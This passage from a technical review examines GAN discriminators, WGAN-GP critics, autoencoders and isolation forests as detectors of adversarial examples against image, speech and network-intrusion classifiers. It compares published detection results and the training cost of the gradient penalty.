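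The drop would be almost as large if the perturbation had no effect on the discriminator at all. The screen's score is the discriminator's probability for whichever class the classifier predicts, so an attack that changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" also changes the score from the probability of "cat" to the probability of "dog". This is the main advantage over reconstruction error and path length, which change only if the perturbation itself moves them, and a perturbation of a few steps out of 255 hardly does.

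### Results on three datasets

The protected classifier, a ResNet-18, was 99.4% accurate on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The attackers were uninformed and chose a wrong class at random for each image. The low-confidence CW attack stopped as soon as the wrong class became the most probable, while the high-confidence version continued until that class's probability exceeded 90%. FGSM used ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05, about 13 of 255 pixel levels, on the other two datasets.

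The table gives pAUC-0.2, on which a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. f-AnoGAN, an earlier detector that doesn't use class labels, combines the error in a GAN's copy of the input with a comparison of the discriminator's hidden features. ADA, an earlier method that Miller and Kesidis helped develop, models the classifier's hidden layers class by class.

| Dataset and attack | Discriminator with class | Generator alone | All three scores | f-AnoGAN | ADA |
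|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW high | 0.192 | 0.153 | 0.192 | 0.098 | 0.172 |
| MNIST, CW low | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.196 | 0.100 | 0.173 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.089 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10, CW high | 0.188 | 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.058 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, CW low | 0.190 | 0.025 | 0.183 | 0.056 | 0.160 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.182 | 0.020 | 0.162 | 0.057 | 0.178 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CW high | 0.153 | – | – | 0.057 | 0.131 |
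| Tiny ImageNet, CW low | 0.159 | – | – | 0.052 | 0.135 |
| Tiny ImageNet, FGSM | 0.150 | – | – | 0.066 | 0.139 |

Against high-confidence CW attacks on CIFAR-10, the discriminator with class labels had a pAUC-0.2 of 0.188, which means it caught 94% of attacks on average over false positive rates up to 20%. f-AnoGAN caught 29%, and the generator caught 9%, slightly worse than guessing. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the discriminator's average fell to 77%. Wang and colleagues note that an AC-GAN becomes harder to train as the number of classes grows and is more likely to collapse early in training.

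Results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on harder images. A simple detector that estimates the density of the classifier's last hidden features scored 0.189 against high-confidence CW on MNIST, about as good as the discriminator, but 0.053 on CIFAR-10.

The test set favours the class-conditional screen because Wang and colleagues used only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. When the classifier mislabels a clean image, the label doesn't match the image, so the screen would probably reject many of these images too. The classifier mislabels 39% of clean images on Tiny ImageNet, and a deployed system could not leave them out. Rejecting wrong answers may be useful, but the operator would see far more rejections than the measured false positive rate suggests.

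### How much the labels contribute

The gap between 0.188 and 0.058 can't be attributed to class labels alone, because f-AnoGAN also differs in its networks, training and score. The cleanest test would compare $D(x)$ alone with $p_D(\hat c\,|\,x)$ alone, but Wang and colleagues report only the two combined. Labels are not enough by themselves, since the generator also had them and still failed on CIFAR-10.

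Their experiment in correcting the classifier's answers suggests that the screen relies mostly on the discriminator's class output to detect attacks. For attacked images that the screen had caught, they replaced the classifier's label with the discriminator's most probable class. This was the true class for 83% of high-confidence CW images on CIFAR-10, and for 84% if they first ruled out the classifier's answer. The perturbations that fooled the classifier had therefore left the discriminator's class output mostly intact. These figures leave out the attacks that the screen missed, on which the discriminator probably did worse.

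The class output acts as a second classifier, and on CIFAR-10 the discriminator has the same ResNet-18 design as the first. The attacker computed the perturbation from the first network's gradients, so it may not fool another network with different weights. An ordinary second classifier, without a GAN, might therefore provide much of the benefit. A perturbation that fooled both networks into predicting the same wrong class would remove the mismatch, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data.

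They also tried training the GAN on the output of the classifier's first convolutional layer instead of on the image. On CIFAR-10 against high-confidence CW, this lowered the pAUC-0.2 slightly, to 0.181. A plot of the classifier's features shows why deeper layers would be worse. At the input, cat photographs altered so that the classifier labels them dogs are well separated from real dogs. By the eleventh convolutional layer they lie between real cats and real dogs, and in the last hidden layer some are very close to real dogs.

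This can be reconciled with Wójcik and colleagues' finding that CW and PGD images often looked normal until the last layer. Their screen flagged activations that were unusual for any normal image, and a cat image altered to be classified as a dog still has ordinary cat activations in the early layers. The class-conditional screen checks whether the activations are normal for a dog, and the mismatch is easiest to detect before the perturbation has grown.

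### Why the generator fails on varied images

On MNIST, the generator's reconstruction error detects adversarial examples for the same reason the class output does. If an attack makes the classifier label a 6 as a 7, the generator can only produce 7s, none of which closely matches the 6. Clean digits of a given class look much alike, so the generator copies them accurately and the threshold can be low.

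CIFAR-10 photographs vary far more. A dog may be any colour, in any pose, against any background, and the generator has to reproduce all of this from one list of random numbers. Wang and colleagues found that its copies of even clean images were poor. If the generator cannot copy a picture of a cat when given the label "cat", giving it the label "dog" may not raise the error much. The error then mainly measures how hard a picture is to copy, much as an autoencoder's error does.

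Defense-GAN, an earlier method, runs a similar search with a generator and no class labels. Its copies of CIFAR-10 images under the high-confidence attack had a mean squared error of 0.0102. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is ten times the error that an attack with ε = 8/255 adds. Wiyatno and colleagues report that Defense-GAN's reconstruction error detected FGSM reliably on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but that the method was less effective as a defence on CIFAR-10.

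Adding the generator's score to the other two also hurt detection on CIFAR-10, lowering the pAUC-0.2 from 0.182 to 0.162 against FGSM and by less against CW. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the three scores and rejected improbable combinations, so the generator's score affected every decision even though it carried almost no information.

### Time to train and run

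The generator's score is also extremely slow, because the search needs many steps of gradient descent for every image, around 300 on MNIST. The discriminator needs one forward pass. Wang and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Dataset | Training the GAN | Discriminator, per image | Generator search, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 min 35 s | 0.00002 s | 2.96 s |
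| CIFAR-10 | 1 h 25 min 57 s | 0.002 s | 12.9 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15 h 13 min 2 s | 0.03 s | – |

At these rates, checking a million CIFAR-10 images one after another would take the discriminator 33 minutes and the generator 149 days. The discriminator is fast enough to run alongside most classifiers. Training takes longer, although Wang and colleagues describe the 15 hours for Tiny ImageNet as comparable to training the classifier. The method also needs a class label for every training image, but a developer who has trained a classifier already has those.

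### An attacker who knows about the discriminator

Wang and colleagues also tested their best detector against an informed attacker, who had the classifier, the discriminator and the detection rule. The attacker looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that would get past both networks:

$$\min_\delta\; f(x+\delta) - \alpha\big(D(x+\delta)+p_D(t\,|\,x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, $f$ is the part of the CW attack that is small when the classifier outputs $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight the attack gives to the screen. The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which is probably a misprint, because a plus would push the discriminator's outputs down and make the image easier to detect. Wang and colleagues also chose $\alpha = 5$ because it let the most images past both networks, whereas with a plus sign the search for $\alpha$ should have favoured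 the smallest value available.

They ran the attack on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with the screen's threshold set for a false positive rate of 14%. They used PGD to hold the perturbation to a fixed size and repeated the test at several sizes. An uninformed attacker almost never beat both the classifier and the screen at any size. The informed attacker could make every image pass, given a large enough perturbation.

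We can learn little about the screen from that last result alone, because an attacker with no limit on the change could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the screen would be right to accept it. Beating both networks did take a larger perturbation and more optimisation steps than beating the classifier alone, so the screen makes an attack harder. But the attacker needs no new technique, since the discriminator is an ordinary neural network and its gradients are as easy to obtain as the classifier's.

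### A 2026 detector for vision sensors

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses a GAN discriminator as a supervised classifier of attacks, rather than an unsupervised detector, in a system for cameras and other vision sensors. The discriminator trained on 100,000 clean images from Tiny ImageNet and 100,000 attacked ones, and learned to sort them into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, adversarial patches, geometric changes such as rotation, and "functional" changes to things like texture.

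The discriminator detected 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones. On the test set of 10,000 clean and 50,000 attacked images, those rates would give a precision of 99.2%, but the published precision is 93.4%. The published figure may be lower because attacks assigned to the wrong category were counted as errors.

The next stage makes ten altered copies of each image, such as by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and features change. The last stage turns five of these measurements into a final category and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The full system's AUROC was 0.961 against FGSM, 0.942 against PGD and 0.883 against geometric changes. Removing the discriminator reportedly lowered the overall figure from 0.921 to 0.875. It is unclear why, because the final decision in the published algorithm depends only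 on the five measurements and not on the discriminator's output.

The supervised training matters most for attacks that the discriminator was not trained on. Boughdiri and colleagues combined PGD with rotation and scaling and got an AUROC of 0.865, but the discriminator had been trained on PGD and on geometric changes separately. CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack are a better test, and the AUROC against these was between 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers ran every experiment offline and have not measured the system's speed, which will depend heavily on the ten extra classifier passes per image.

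## WGAN-GP critics and the cost of the gradient penalty

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, whose score can be any number instead of a probability. Training also limits how quickly the score can change with the input. This limit makes GANs much easier to train, but it could make the critic a poor screen, because a small perturbation can then change the score only slightly.

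### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If every real data point is at 0 on a line and every generated one is at 3, the distance is 3. If the generator improves and its points move to 1, the distance falls to 1. The best ordinary discriminator would separate the two groups perfectly in both cases, so its loss would be the same. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) cite this kind of discontinuity as a source of trouble in training ordinary GANs.

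Calculating the distance directly means searching over every way of pairing real points with generated ones, which is impractical for images. A theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent form that a neural network can approximate:

$$W = \max_{f}\ \Big(\underset{\text{real } x}{\text{average}}\ f(x) \;-\; \underset{\text{generated } \tilde x}{\text{average}}\ f(\tilde x)\Big), \qquad |f(a)-f(b)| \le \|a-b\|$$

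The function $f$ is the critic, and it gives real data high scores. The condition on the right requires its Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. In the example, $f(x) = -x$ scores the real points 0 and the generated ones −3, a gap of 3, which is the true distance. Without the condition, $f(x) = -100x$ would give a gap of 300, and the critic could increase the gap without limit by scaling up its scores. With a limit of $K$ instead of 1, the largest gap is $K$ times the distance.

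The first Wasserstein GAN enforced a Lipschitz constraint on its critic by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01. Its inventors, whom Haloui and colleagues quote, called this "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed most weights to the ends of that range and produced critics that were far too simple. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients also grew or shrank exponentially across layers.

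### The gradient penalty

A differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its gradient is never longer than 1. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore added a term to the critic's loss that penalises gradients of any other length:

$$L = \underset{\tilde x}{\text{average}}\ D(\tilde x) - \underset{x}{\text{average}}\ D(x) + \lambda\ \underset{\hat x}{\text{average}}\ \big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1\big)^2$$

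Here $D$ is the critic, and $\hat x = t x + (1-t)\tilde x$ is a random mixture of a real image and a generated one, with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$ in every experiment, so a gradient of length 1.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1 and one of length 1.5 incurs a penalty of 2.5. Training updates the critic five times for each generator update, because the gap in scores approximates the Wasserstein distance only when the critic is close to optimal.

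A gradient of length 0.5 also receives a penalty of 2.5, although it is within the limit. The penalty favours a length of exactly 1 because the best possible critic has a gradient of that length almost everywhere on the real and generated data. Gulrajani and colleagues also tried penalising only gradients longer than 1, and found no statistically significant difference.

The gradient penalty made training far more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues built 200 random pairs of generator and critic and trained each pair on small ImageNet pictures, once as a WGAN-GP and once as an ordinary GAN. They counted a run as successful if it reached an Inception score (a measure of the quality and variety of generated images) of 5. WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 pairs and the ordinary GAN with 42. Reliable training also matters for a screen, because a collapsed generator can cause false alarms. Haloui and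 colleagues' ordinary GAN collapsed on data made up of seven clusters of points. A WGAN-GP generator covered all seven, though some of its points fell between them.

### How far an attack can move the score

If the critic's Lipschitz constant is $K$, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the score by at most

$$|D(x+\delta)-D(x)| \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

A perturbation that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so with $K = 1$ it can change the score by at most 1.74. The CW perturbations that Liu and colleagues measured had lengths of up to 0.18, which limits the change to 0.18. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) uses even smaller perturbations, counting a CW attack on CIFAR-10 as successful only if the perturbation's length is within 33/255, or 0.13.

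These lengths assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Many GANs, including Gulrajani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, use values from −1 to 1. This doubles both the length of every perturbation and the distances between normal images, so their ratio stays the same.

Whether a change of 1.74 is enough for detection depends on how much the scores of normal images vary. Two unrelated photographs might be 11 apart, so a critic with $K = 1$ could give them scores that differ by up to 11. The actual spread varies between critics, and Haloui and colleagues plot their critic's scores but don't report their spread. The table therefore uses a range of invented spreads. It assumes that normal scores follow a bell curve, that the threshold rejects the lowest 5% of them, and that the attack lowers every score by the full amount the limit allows.

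| Standard deviation of normal scores | Detected at length 1.74 | Detected at length 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 10% |
| 1 | 54% | 7% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |

Even in the best case for the defender, the critic hardly detects the CW attack. It detects the larger attack reliably only if its scores for normal images all fall within a narrow range.

Most attacks would lower the score by much less than the limit, because only a perturbation directly opposite to the critic's gradient can reach it. Gulrajani and colleagues prove that, on the line between a generated image and the real image paired with it, the optimal critic's gradient points at the real image. A small step at right angles to that line barely changes the score, even if it makes the classifier mislabel the image.

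If the attack's direction is unrelated to the critic's gradient, most of the perturbation cancels out, as it does along an isolation forest's random slanted cuts. The score then typically changes by only 0.03 (0.003 for the CW attack) and is as likely to rise as to fall. In practice the directions may be related, since the classifier and the critic train on the same images, so the true change is probably between 0.03 and 1.74.

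An ordinary discriminator is trained without a gradient penalty, so it may react strongly to faint patterns. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) describes an argument by Schäfer and colleagues that an unconstrained discriminator can defeat the generator by picking up errors too small for people to see. This sensitivity is a problem when training a generator, but a screen needs it. However, the discriminator learns to detect the generator's errors, and an attack may leave a different pattern.

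### Whether the limit holds near real images

The calculation assumed $K = 1$, which the penalty does not guarantee. One reason is that the critic can profit from breaking the rule slightly. Suppose a critic with gradients of length 1 achieves a gap of $W$, and training multiplies all its scores by $g$. The gap grows to $gW$ and the penalty becomes $\lambda(g-1)^2$. The loss is lowest at

$$g = 1 + \frac{W}{2\lambda}$$

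With $\lambda = 10$ and a gap of 5 between real and generated samples, the critic's gradient has a length of 1.25, so an attack of length 1.74 could change the score by about 2.2. The gradient's length approaches 1 as the generator improves and the gap closes.

The gradient penalty applies only at sampled mixtures of real and generated images. According to *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018), early generated images can be so far from real ones that the mixtures are too, and the penalty then doesn't limit the critic's gradient around real data until the generated images get close.

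The problem remains later in training, though it is smaller. If a real photograph and a generated one are 11 apart, about 16% of the mixtures between them fall within 1.74 of the real one, but they all lie on one line. An FGSM perturbation moves the photograph nearly perpendicular to this line, so the attacked image ends up about 1.74 from the closest point on it. The penalty limits the gradient in all directions at each mixture, so the critic can't be steep right beside the line, but it could still become steeper over a distance of 1.74.

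The theory requires a gradient of length 1 between a generated image and its best match among real images, but WGAN-GP pairs them at random during training. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) reports the objection that the best critic need not have a gradient of length 1 between random pairs. It also mentions an attempt to penalize the gradient at small random perturbations of real and generated images, which is much closer to where a screen needs the gradient to be limited. This brought no significant improvement over applying the penalty along the lines between paired images, but the aim was to train a better GAN, not to detect attacks.

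The available tests suggest these problems are real. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, report that their method enforced the limit effectively while other standard methods failed to. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* concludes that the WGAN-GP loss does not approximate the Wasserstein distance in any meaningful sense. A low score therefore can't be read as a distance from the normal data.

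A defender can test a particular critic by computing the length of its gradient at thousands of held-out images, both normal and attacked. The largest value found is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$, since the critic could be steeper elsewhere, but it gives a rough check on whether $K$ is close to 1.

### A score with no fixed zero

Adding 100 to all of a critic's scores doesn't change the loss, because the gap between the average scores for real and generated images stays the same, and so do the gradients. Two equally good critics could therefore give normal images average scores of −40 and 60. The scale of the scores is also a choice, because multiplying a function by a constant changes its Lipschitz constant by the same factor, as *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) points out. A defender can't interpret a score of 3 without knowing how that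 critic scores normal images, and has to set a new threshold after every retraining.

Haloui and colleagues treated an input as a possible anomaly if its score fell outside the range of scores on the training data. Checking both ends of the range makes sense because a critic may give an unfamiliar input an unusually high score. But a single odd training image can widen the range, so percentile cutoffs, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th, are more stable.

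Setting the range on training data instead of held-out images is also risky, because the critic may score its training images higher than new ones, and the defender would then reject too many normal images. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large GANs on only 1,000 MNIST digits, the critic's losses on training and validation images diverged, a sign that it was memorising.

### Tests of the critic's score

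Haloui and colleagues tested the raw score on ordinary anomalies. On the seven two-dimensional clusters, the critic gave unusual scores to many points outside the data, and they judged that it might be useful there. They then trained a convolutional version on the digits 1 to 9 and scored the whole MNIST test set. The critic failed to separate the zeros, which were not in its training data, from the other digits. They suspect that the higher dimension of the images caused the failure.

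This is a bad sign for detecting attacks, because a zero differs from other digits far more than an attacked image differs from the original. The GAN itself had probably learned the digits well, since Haloui and colleagues detected zeros with an area under the precision-recall curve of 97% when they added an encoder and used the generator's reconstruction error instead. The average over all ten digits was 77%, compared with about 35% for guessing under the split they describe.

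There appears to be no published test of a raw WGAN-GP critic on FGSM, PGD or CW images. Santhanam and Grnarova ran the nearest test, but their discriminator came from an ordinary GAN without a Wasserstein loss or gradient penalty. A fair comparison would need only two GANs with the same networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, both tested on the same attacked images.

Other researchers have trained WGAN-GP models but used parts other than the critic for detection. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) detected FGSM images by searching for the generator's closest copy of each image, with up to 400 steps from each of 10 random starting points. Very small perturbations were still hard to detect at low false positive rates.

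*A robust anomaly detector for imbalanced industrial internet of things data* (Riaz, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of several critics with reconstruction error to find industrial faults. It reports a precision of 93.6%, a detection rate of 94.7% and an F1 score of 95.8%. An F1 score cannot be higher than both precision and detection rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

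Developers still choose WGAN-GP to generate data, especially when they have little training data. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (Huynh, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses it rather than a diffusion model to generate pictures of bacteria because the data came from only 22 isolates.

### What f-AnoGAN measures

f-AnoGAN, which did poorly in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, is built on a WGAN-GP, so its results might seem to settle the matter. They don't, because its score never uses the critic's final output.

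Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, designed it to speed up an earlier method that searched for the generator's closest copy of each image. They first train a WGAN-GP on normal images and freeze it. They then train an encoder $E$, which turns an image into input numbers for the generator $G$, so that $G(E(x))$ resembles $x$. The anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\|x-G(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{d}\,\|h(x)-h(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

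The first term is the mean squared error of the copy over the image's $n$ values. In the second term, $h$ is the vector of $d$ values from an inner layer of the critic, and $\kappa$ is the term's weight. *Anomaly Detection in Astronomical Images with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses a similar score to find unusual galaxies, with features from the critic's second-to-last layer.

Both terms in the f-AnoGAN score depend on how well the generator copies the image, so poor copies of clean photographs can hide an attack, as with other reconstruction errors. The gradient penalty constrains only the critic's final score. An inner layer can stretch a perturbation tenfold if later layers shrink it again, so the features might change under an attack that leaves the score unchanged. The f-AnoGAN results therefore cannot show whether the critic's score alone would do better or worse.

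In *Unsupervised Adversarial Learning of Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, Berg, Felsberg and Ahlberg tested f-AnoGAN on car photographs mixed with other CIFAR-10 images and on microscope pictures of cells mixed with debris. The AUROC was 0.45 on both, slightly worse than guessing. Low-contrast images tend to have small copying errors whether or not they are unusual, so Berg and colleagues rescaled the brightness of each image and its copy before comparing them. This raised the AUROC of the copying error alone from 0.41 to 0.54 on the photographs and from 0.40 to 0.78 on the cells. Adding a term based on the discriminator did not help.

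### The work in one critic update

The gradient penalty slows training because it contains a gradient that the training algorithm has to differentiate again. If one forward pass through the critic takes 1 unit of computation, a backward pass takes about 2, because each layer has to compute gradients for both its input and its weights.

Each penalty calculation starts with a forward pass on the mixed images and a backward pass to their pixels. The backward pass takes only as much compute as the forward pass, because it needs no gradients for the weights. Differentiating through both passes then takes about twice their combined compute.

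| Step | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes on real and generated images | 2 | 2 |
| Backward passes for both | 4 | 4 |
| Forward pass on mixed images | – | 1 |
| Gradient with respect to their pixels | – | 1 |
| Differentiating through those two steps | – | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The penalty therefore roughly doubles the work. The increase can be smaller if the critic uses only linear layers and ReLUs, functions that set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, so software that takes advantage of this can skip half of the last step. The total is then 10, or 1.7 times the work without the penalty.

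The five critic updates increase the work by a larger factor than the penalty does. If the generator is as large as the critic, an ordinary GAN with one discriminator update per generator update needs about 12 units per cycle: 6 to update the discriminator, 1 to generate images for it and 5 to update the generator. Five critic updates without a penalty raise this to 40, and the penalty raises it to 70, nearly six times the work of the ordinary GAN.

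Published timings are consistent with the direction of this estimate but can't confirm its size. Gulrajani and colleagues plotted image quality against time on CIFAR-10 and found that WGAN-GP improved more slowly than DCGAN, an ordinary convolutional GAN, but its quality was steadier at the end. Their plot combines the time per update with the number of updates needed. Berg and colleagues report about 16 hours to train f-AnoGAN's WGAN-GP on some 526,000 cell images, plus an hour for the encoder. With seven passes through the data in batches of 16, that is about a quarter of a second per batch, but they did not time the same networks without the penalty.

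### Memory and batch normalisation

To differentiate through a computation, software must keep the intermediate results in memory. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that the penalty also requires keeping the intermediate results of the gradient calculation. This roughly doubles the memory needed for the mixed images' results. If the software holds the results for the real, generated and mixed images together, the total rises from two sets to about four. Processing the images one after another reduces the peak to about two. Haloui and colleagues found that common libraries in 2018 could not compute the second derivatives for recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, so they switched to convolutional ones.

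The penalty also conflicts with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over the whole batch, so that changing one image also changes the scores of the others. The penalty is only valid if each image's score depends on that image alone. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore removed batch normalisation from the critic and recommend layer normalisation, which rescales each image using only its own values. But *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* warns that layer normalisation contributes its own factor to the network's Lipschitz bound, which complicates any attempt to calculate $K$ from the weights.

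### Training once and scoring many times

This extra computation is needed only during training. Scoring an image takes one forward pass through the critic, as it would with an ordinary discriminator with the same layers. Gulrajani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 critic performs about 270 million multiplications per image, compared with about 13 million for the autoencoder alone in Liu and colleagues' two-number screen.

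Gulrajani and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 100,000 generator updates with batches of 64. At 70 units per cycle, training took about as much work as scoring 450 million images. A system that checks a million images a day would use more compute for training than for its first year of scoring. Training an ordinary GAN for the same number of cycles would take about as much work as scoring 77 million images. The difference matters most to a defender who retrains often, for example because new cameras or products keep changing what normal images look like.

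### Cheaper ways to limit the critic

Spectral normalisation limits the weights instead of the gradients. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the most the layer can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by this value gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a chain of such layers with ReLUs between them has a constant of at most 1. *Forecasting Voltage Time Series under Anomalies Using a WGAN Model* (2026) lists this method alongside the gradient penalty. Approximating the singular value takes two small matrix multiplications per layer, which add almost nothing to the 6 units of a critic update.

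The limit then holds at every input, including attacked images. But for convolutional layers, developers usually compute the singular value from a reshaped filter, and the true constant of a 3 × 3 layer can be up to three times larger. *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* adds that limiting every layer separately restricts what the network can learn. Multiplying the layers' limits also gives a loose bound, so the whole critic may be much less sensitive than the bound allows. When the critic is used as a screen, a guaranteed limit ensures that small attacks barely change the score.

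Developers can also move the penalty. In the general form that *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives, the points at which to apply it are a free choice. One common version uses only real images and pushes the gradient there towards 0 instead of 1:

$$\gamma\ \underset{\text{real } x}{\text{average}}\ \|\nabla_x D(x)\|_2^2$$

This reuses the forward pass on real images, which lowers the total from 12 units to about 9. But it makes the score as flat as possible around normal images, where a screen needs it to change. A critic trained this way could still detect inputs far from the data but should be worse at detecting faint perturbations.

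Applying the ordinary penalty only every few updates saves more computation. If the developer applies it at every 16th update, the extra 6 units average about 0.4 per update, for a total of 6.4. Multiplying the penalty weight by 16 keeps its average strength the same, though the critic's gradients can drift between penalties.

| Method | Where it limits the critic | Work per critic update |
|---|---|---|
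| No limit | nowhere | 6 |
| Gradient penalty at every update | between real and generated images | 12 |
| Gradient penalty at every 16th update | between real and generated images | 6.4 |
| Penalty on real images only | at real images | 9 |
| Spectral normalisation | everywhere | slightly over 6 |

Kwon and colleagues avoid gradient penalties by building the critic's objective from a different result in optimal transport theory. They report that this takes less computation than other methods and produces competitive images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also estimates the best critic more accurately, so it would be a good way to test whether a critic that obeys the Lipschitz constraint can detect attacks.

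## Side-by-side tests on speech, network traffic and multimodal models

Much of the evidence on images comes from comparing a new screen with other researchers' published results for competing screens, often obtained with different classifiers and false positive rates. In a few studies on other kinds of data, the comparison is more direct because the same researchers run an autoencoder and an isolation forest on the same inputs. These tests rarely include GAN discriminators or critics.

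### Speech with hidden commands

An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a person hears the original words but a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, contain 160,000 values, slightly more than a 224 × 224 colour photograph does.

*Comparing Unsupervised Detection Algorithms for Audio Adversarial Examples* (Choosaksakunwiboon, Pizzi and Kao, 2022) tests several detectors on such recordings, all trained without adversarial examples. Besides an autoencoder and an isolation forest, they include a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a distribution over possible codes instead of a single point, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training data and rejects whatever falls outside. The paper links to a recogniser built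 for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

Some of the detectors, including the isolation forest, worked against a simple attack. A second attack hid its noise from human listeners by placing it at frequencies near louder parts of the speech, which drown it out. An autoencoder still detected a high share of these recordings, but with slightly more false alarms. Hidden noise may be harder to detect because it follows the loudness of the speech, whereas noise at a constant level stands out in the pauses between words.

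The forest more likely received a compact description of the audio than raw samples. Each tree checks at most eight values, so success on raw samples would be surprising. *Adversarial Detection in the Audio Domain*, the summary of a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, mentions a "two-stage training framework", which could mean that the first stage learns such a description and the second looks for anomalies in it. The summary is so similar to the paper's that both probably describe the same experiments, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

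### An autoencoder on a classifier's reasons

An intrusion detection system classifies network traffic as normal or malicious, usually from a few dozen numbers per connection, such as packet counts and the time between packets. An attacker tries to alter malicious traffic slightly so that the classifier labels it normal.

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, run an autoencoder on an explanation of the classifier's output instead of on the traffic itself. The explanation comes from SHAP, a method that gives each of the $M$ input features a share of the credit for the output. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\phi_0$ its average output, the shares $\phi_j$ satisfy

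$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j$$

This helps with small perturbations. If an attack lowers the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.05, the sum of the shares must fall by about 0.90, even if the input has barely changed. Reconstruction error on the raw input need not change much in that case.

Sharma and colleagues used CIC-IoT2023, a collection of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices in a test network, with 39 features per record. They set the threshold at 0.02, the 99th percentile of the autoencoder's errors on clean validation data. The attackers knew the classifier but not the screen. Out of 10,000 adversarial inputs per attack, the autoencoder missed 52 made with FGSM, 96 with DeepFool and none with PGD. It wrongly rejected 45 of 10,000 clean inputs, and its AUROC was about 0.999 against all three attacks.

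These are among the best figures for any autoencoder screen, but the test may have been easy. According to the method section, the autoencoder's inputs come only from traffic whose true label is malicious. For such traffic, the shares add up to a "malicious" output when the classifier is right and a "normal" one after a successful attack. The autoencoder might therefore detect attacks from that total alone. Harmless traffic also has a "normal" total, so such a screen could reject much of it. If the 10,000 clean test inputs were all malicious traffic too, the false positive rate of 0.45% doesn't measure how often the screen would reject harmless connections, which make up most of a working network's traffic.

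Sharma and colleagues do not test an autoencoder on the 39 raw features, so their results don't show how much the explanations help. They also don't give perturbation sizes. Their baseline, an "adversarially trained" autoencoder, has 265 false alarms and 790 to 3,351 misses per attack. They describe it in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as trained only on clean data.

They also report how each attack changed the importance of each feature. The time between packets, for example, ranked 33rd on clean traffic, second under FGSM and fourth under PGD. But the FGSM and DeepFool columns match to every printed digit for all 39 features, even though the two attacks produced different numbers of misses, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

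FGSM and PGD can also create records that real traffic could not produce. The 39 features include the minimum, average and maximum packet size, and an attack that changes each one separately may push the average above the maximum. A simple rule could reject that record without an autoencoder.

### A forest in front of six classifiers

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) puts an isolation forest in front of an intrusion detection system. The forest trains on clean traffic and flags inputs that are too unusual, which the system labels as malicious. The remaining inputs pass through a filter that replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours, and then six classifiers vote on the label.

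Zaman and Shahzad used three public collections of network traffic. On the main one, CIC-IDS-2017, they reduced 80 features to at most 50. They attacked a neural network with FGSM at ε = 0.1, on features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a random forest (a supervised classifier made of decision trees) with ZOO.

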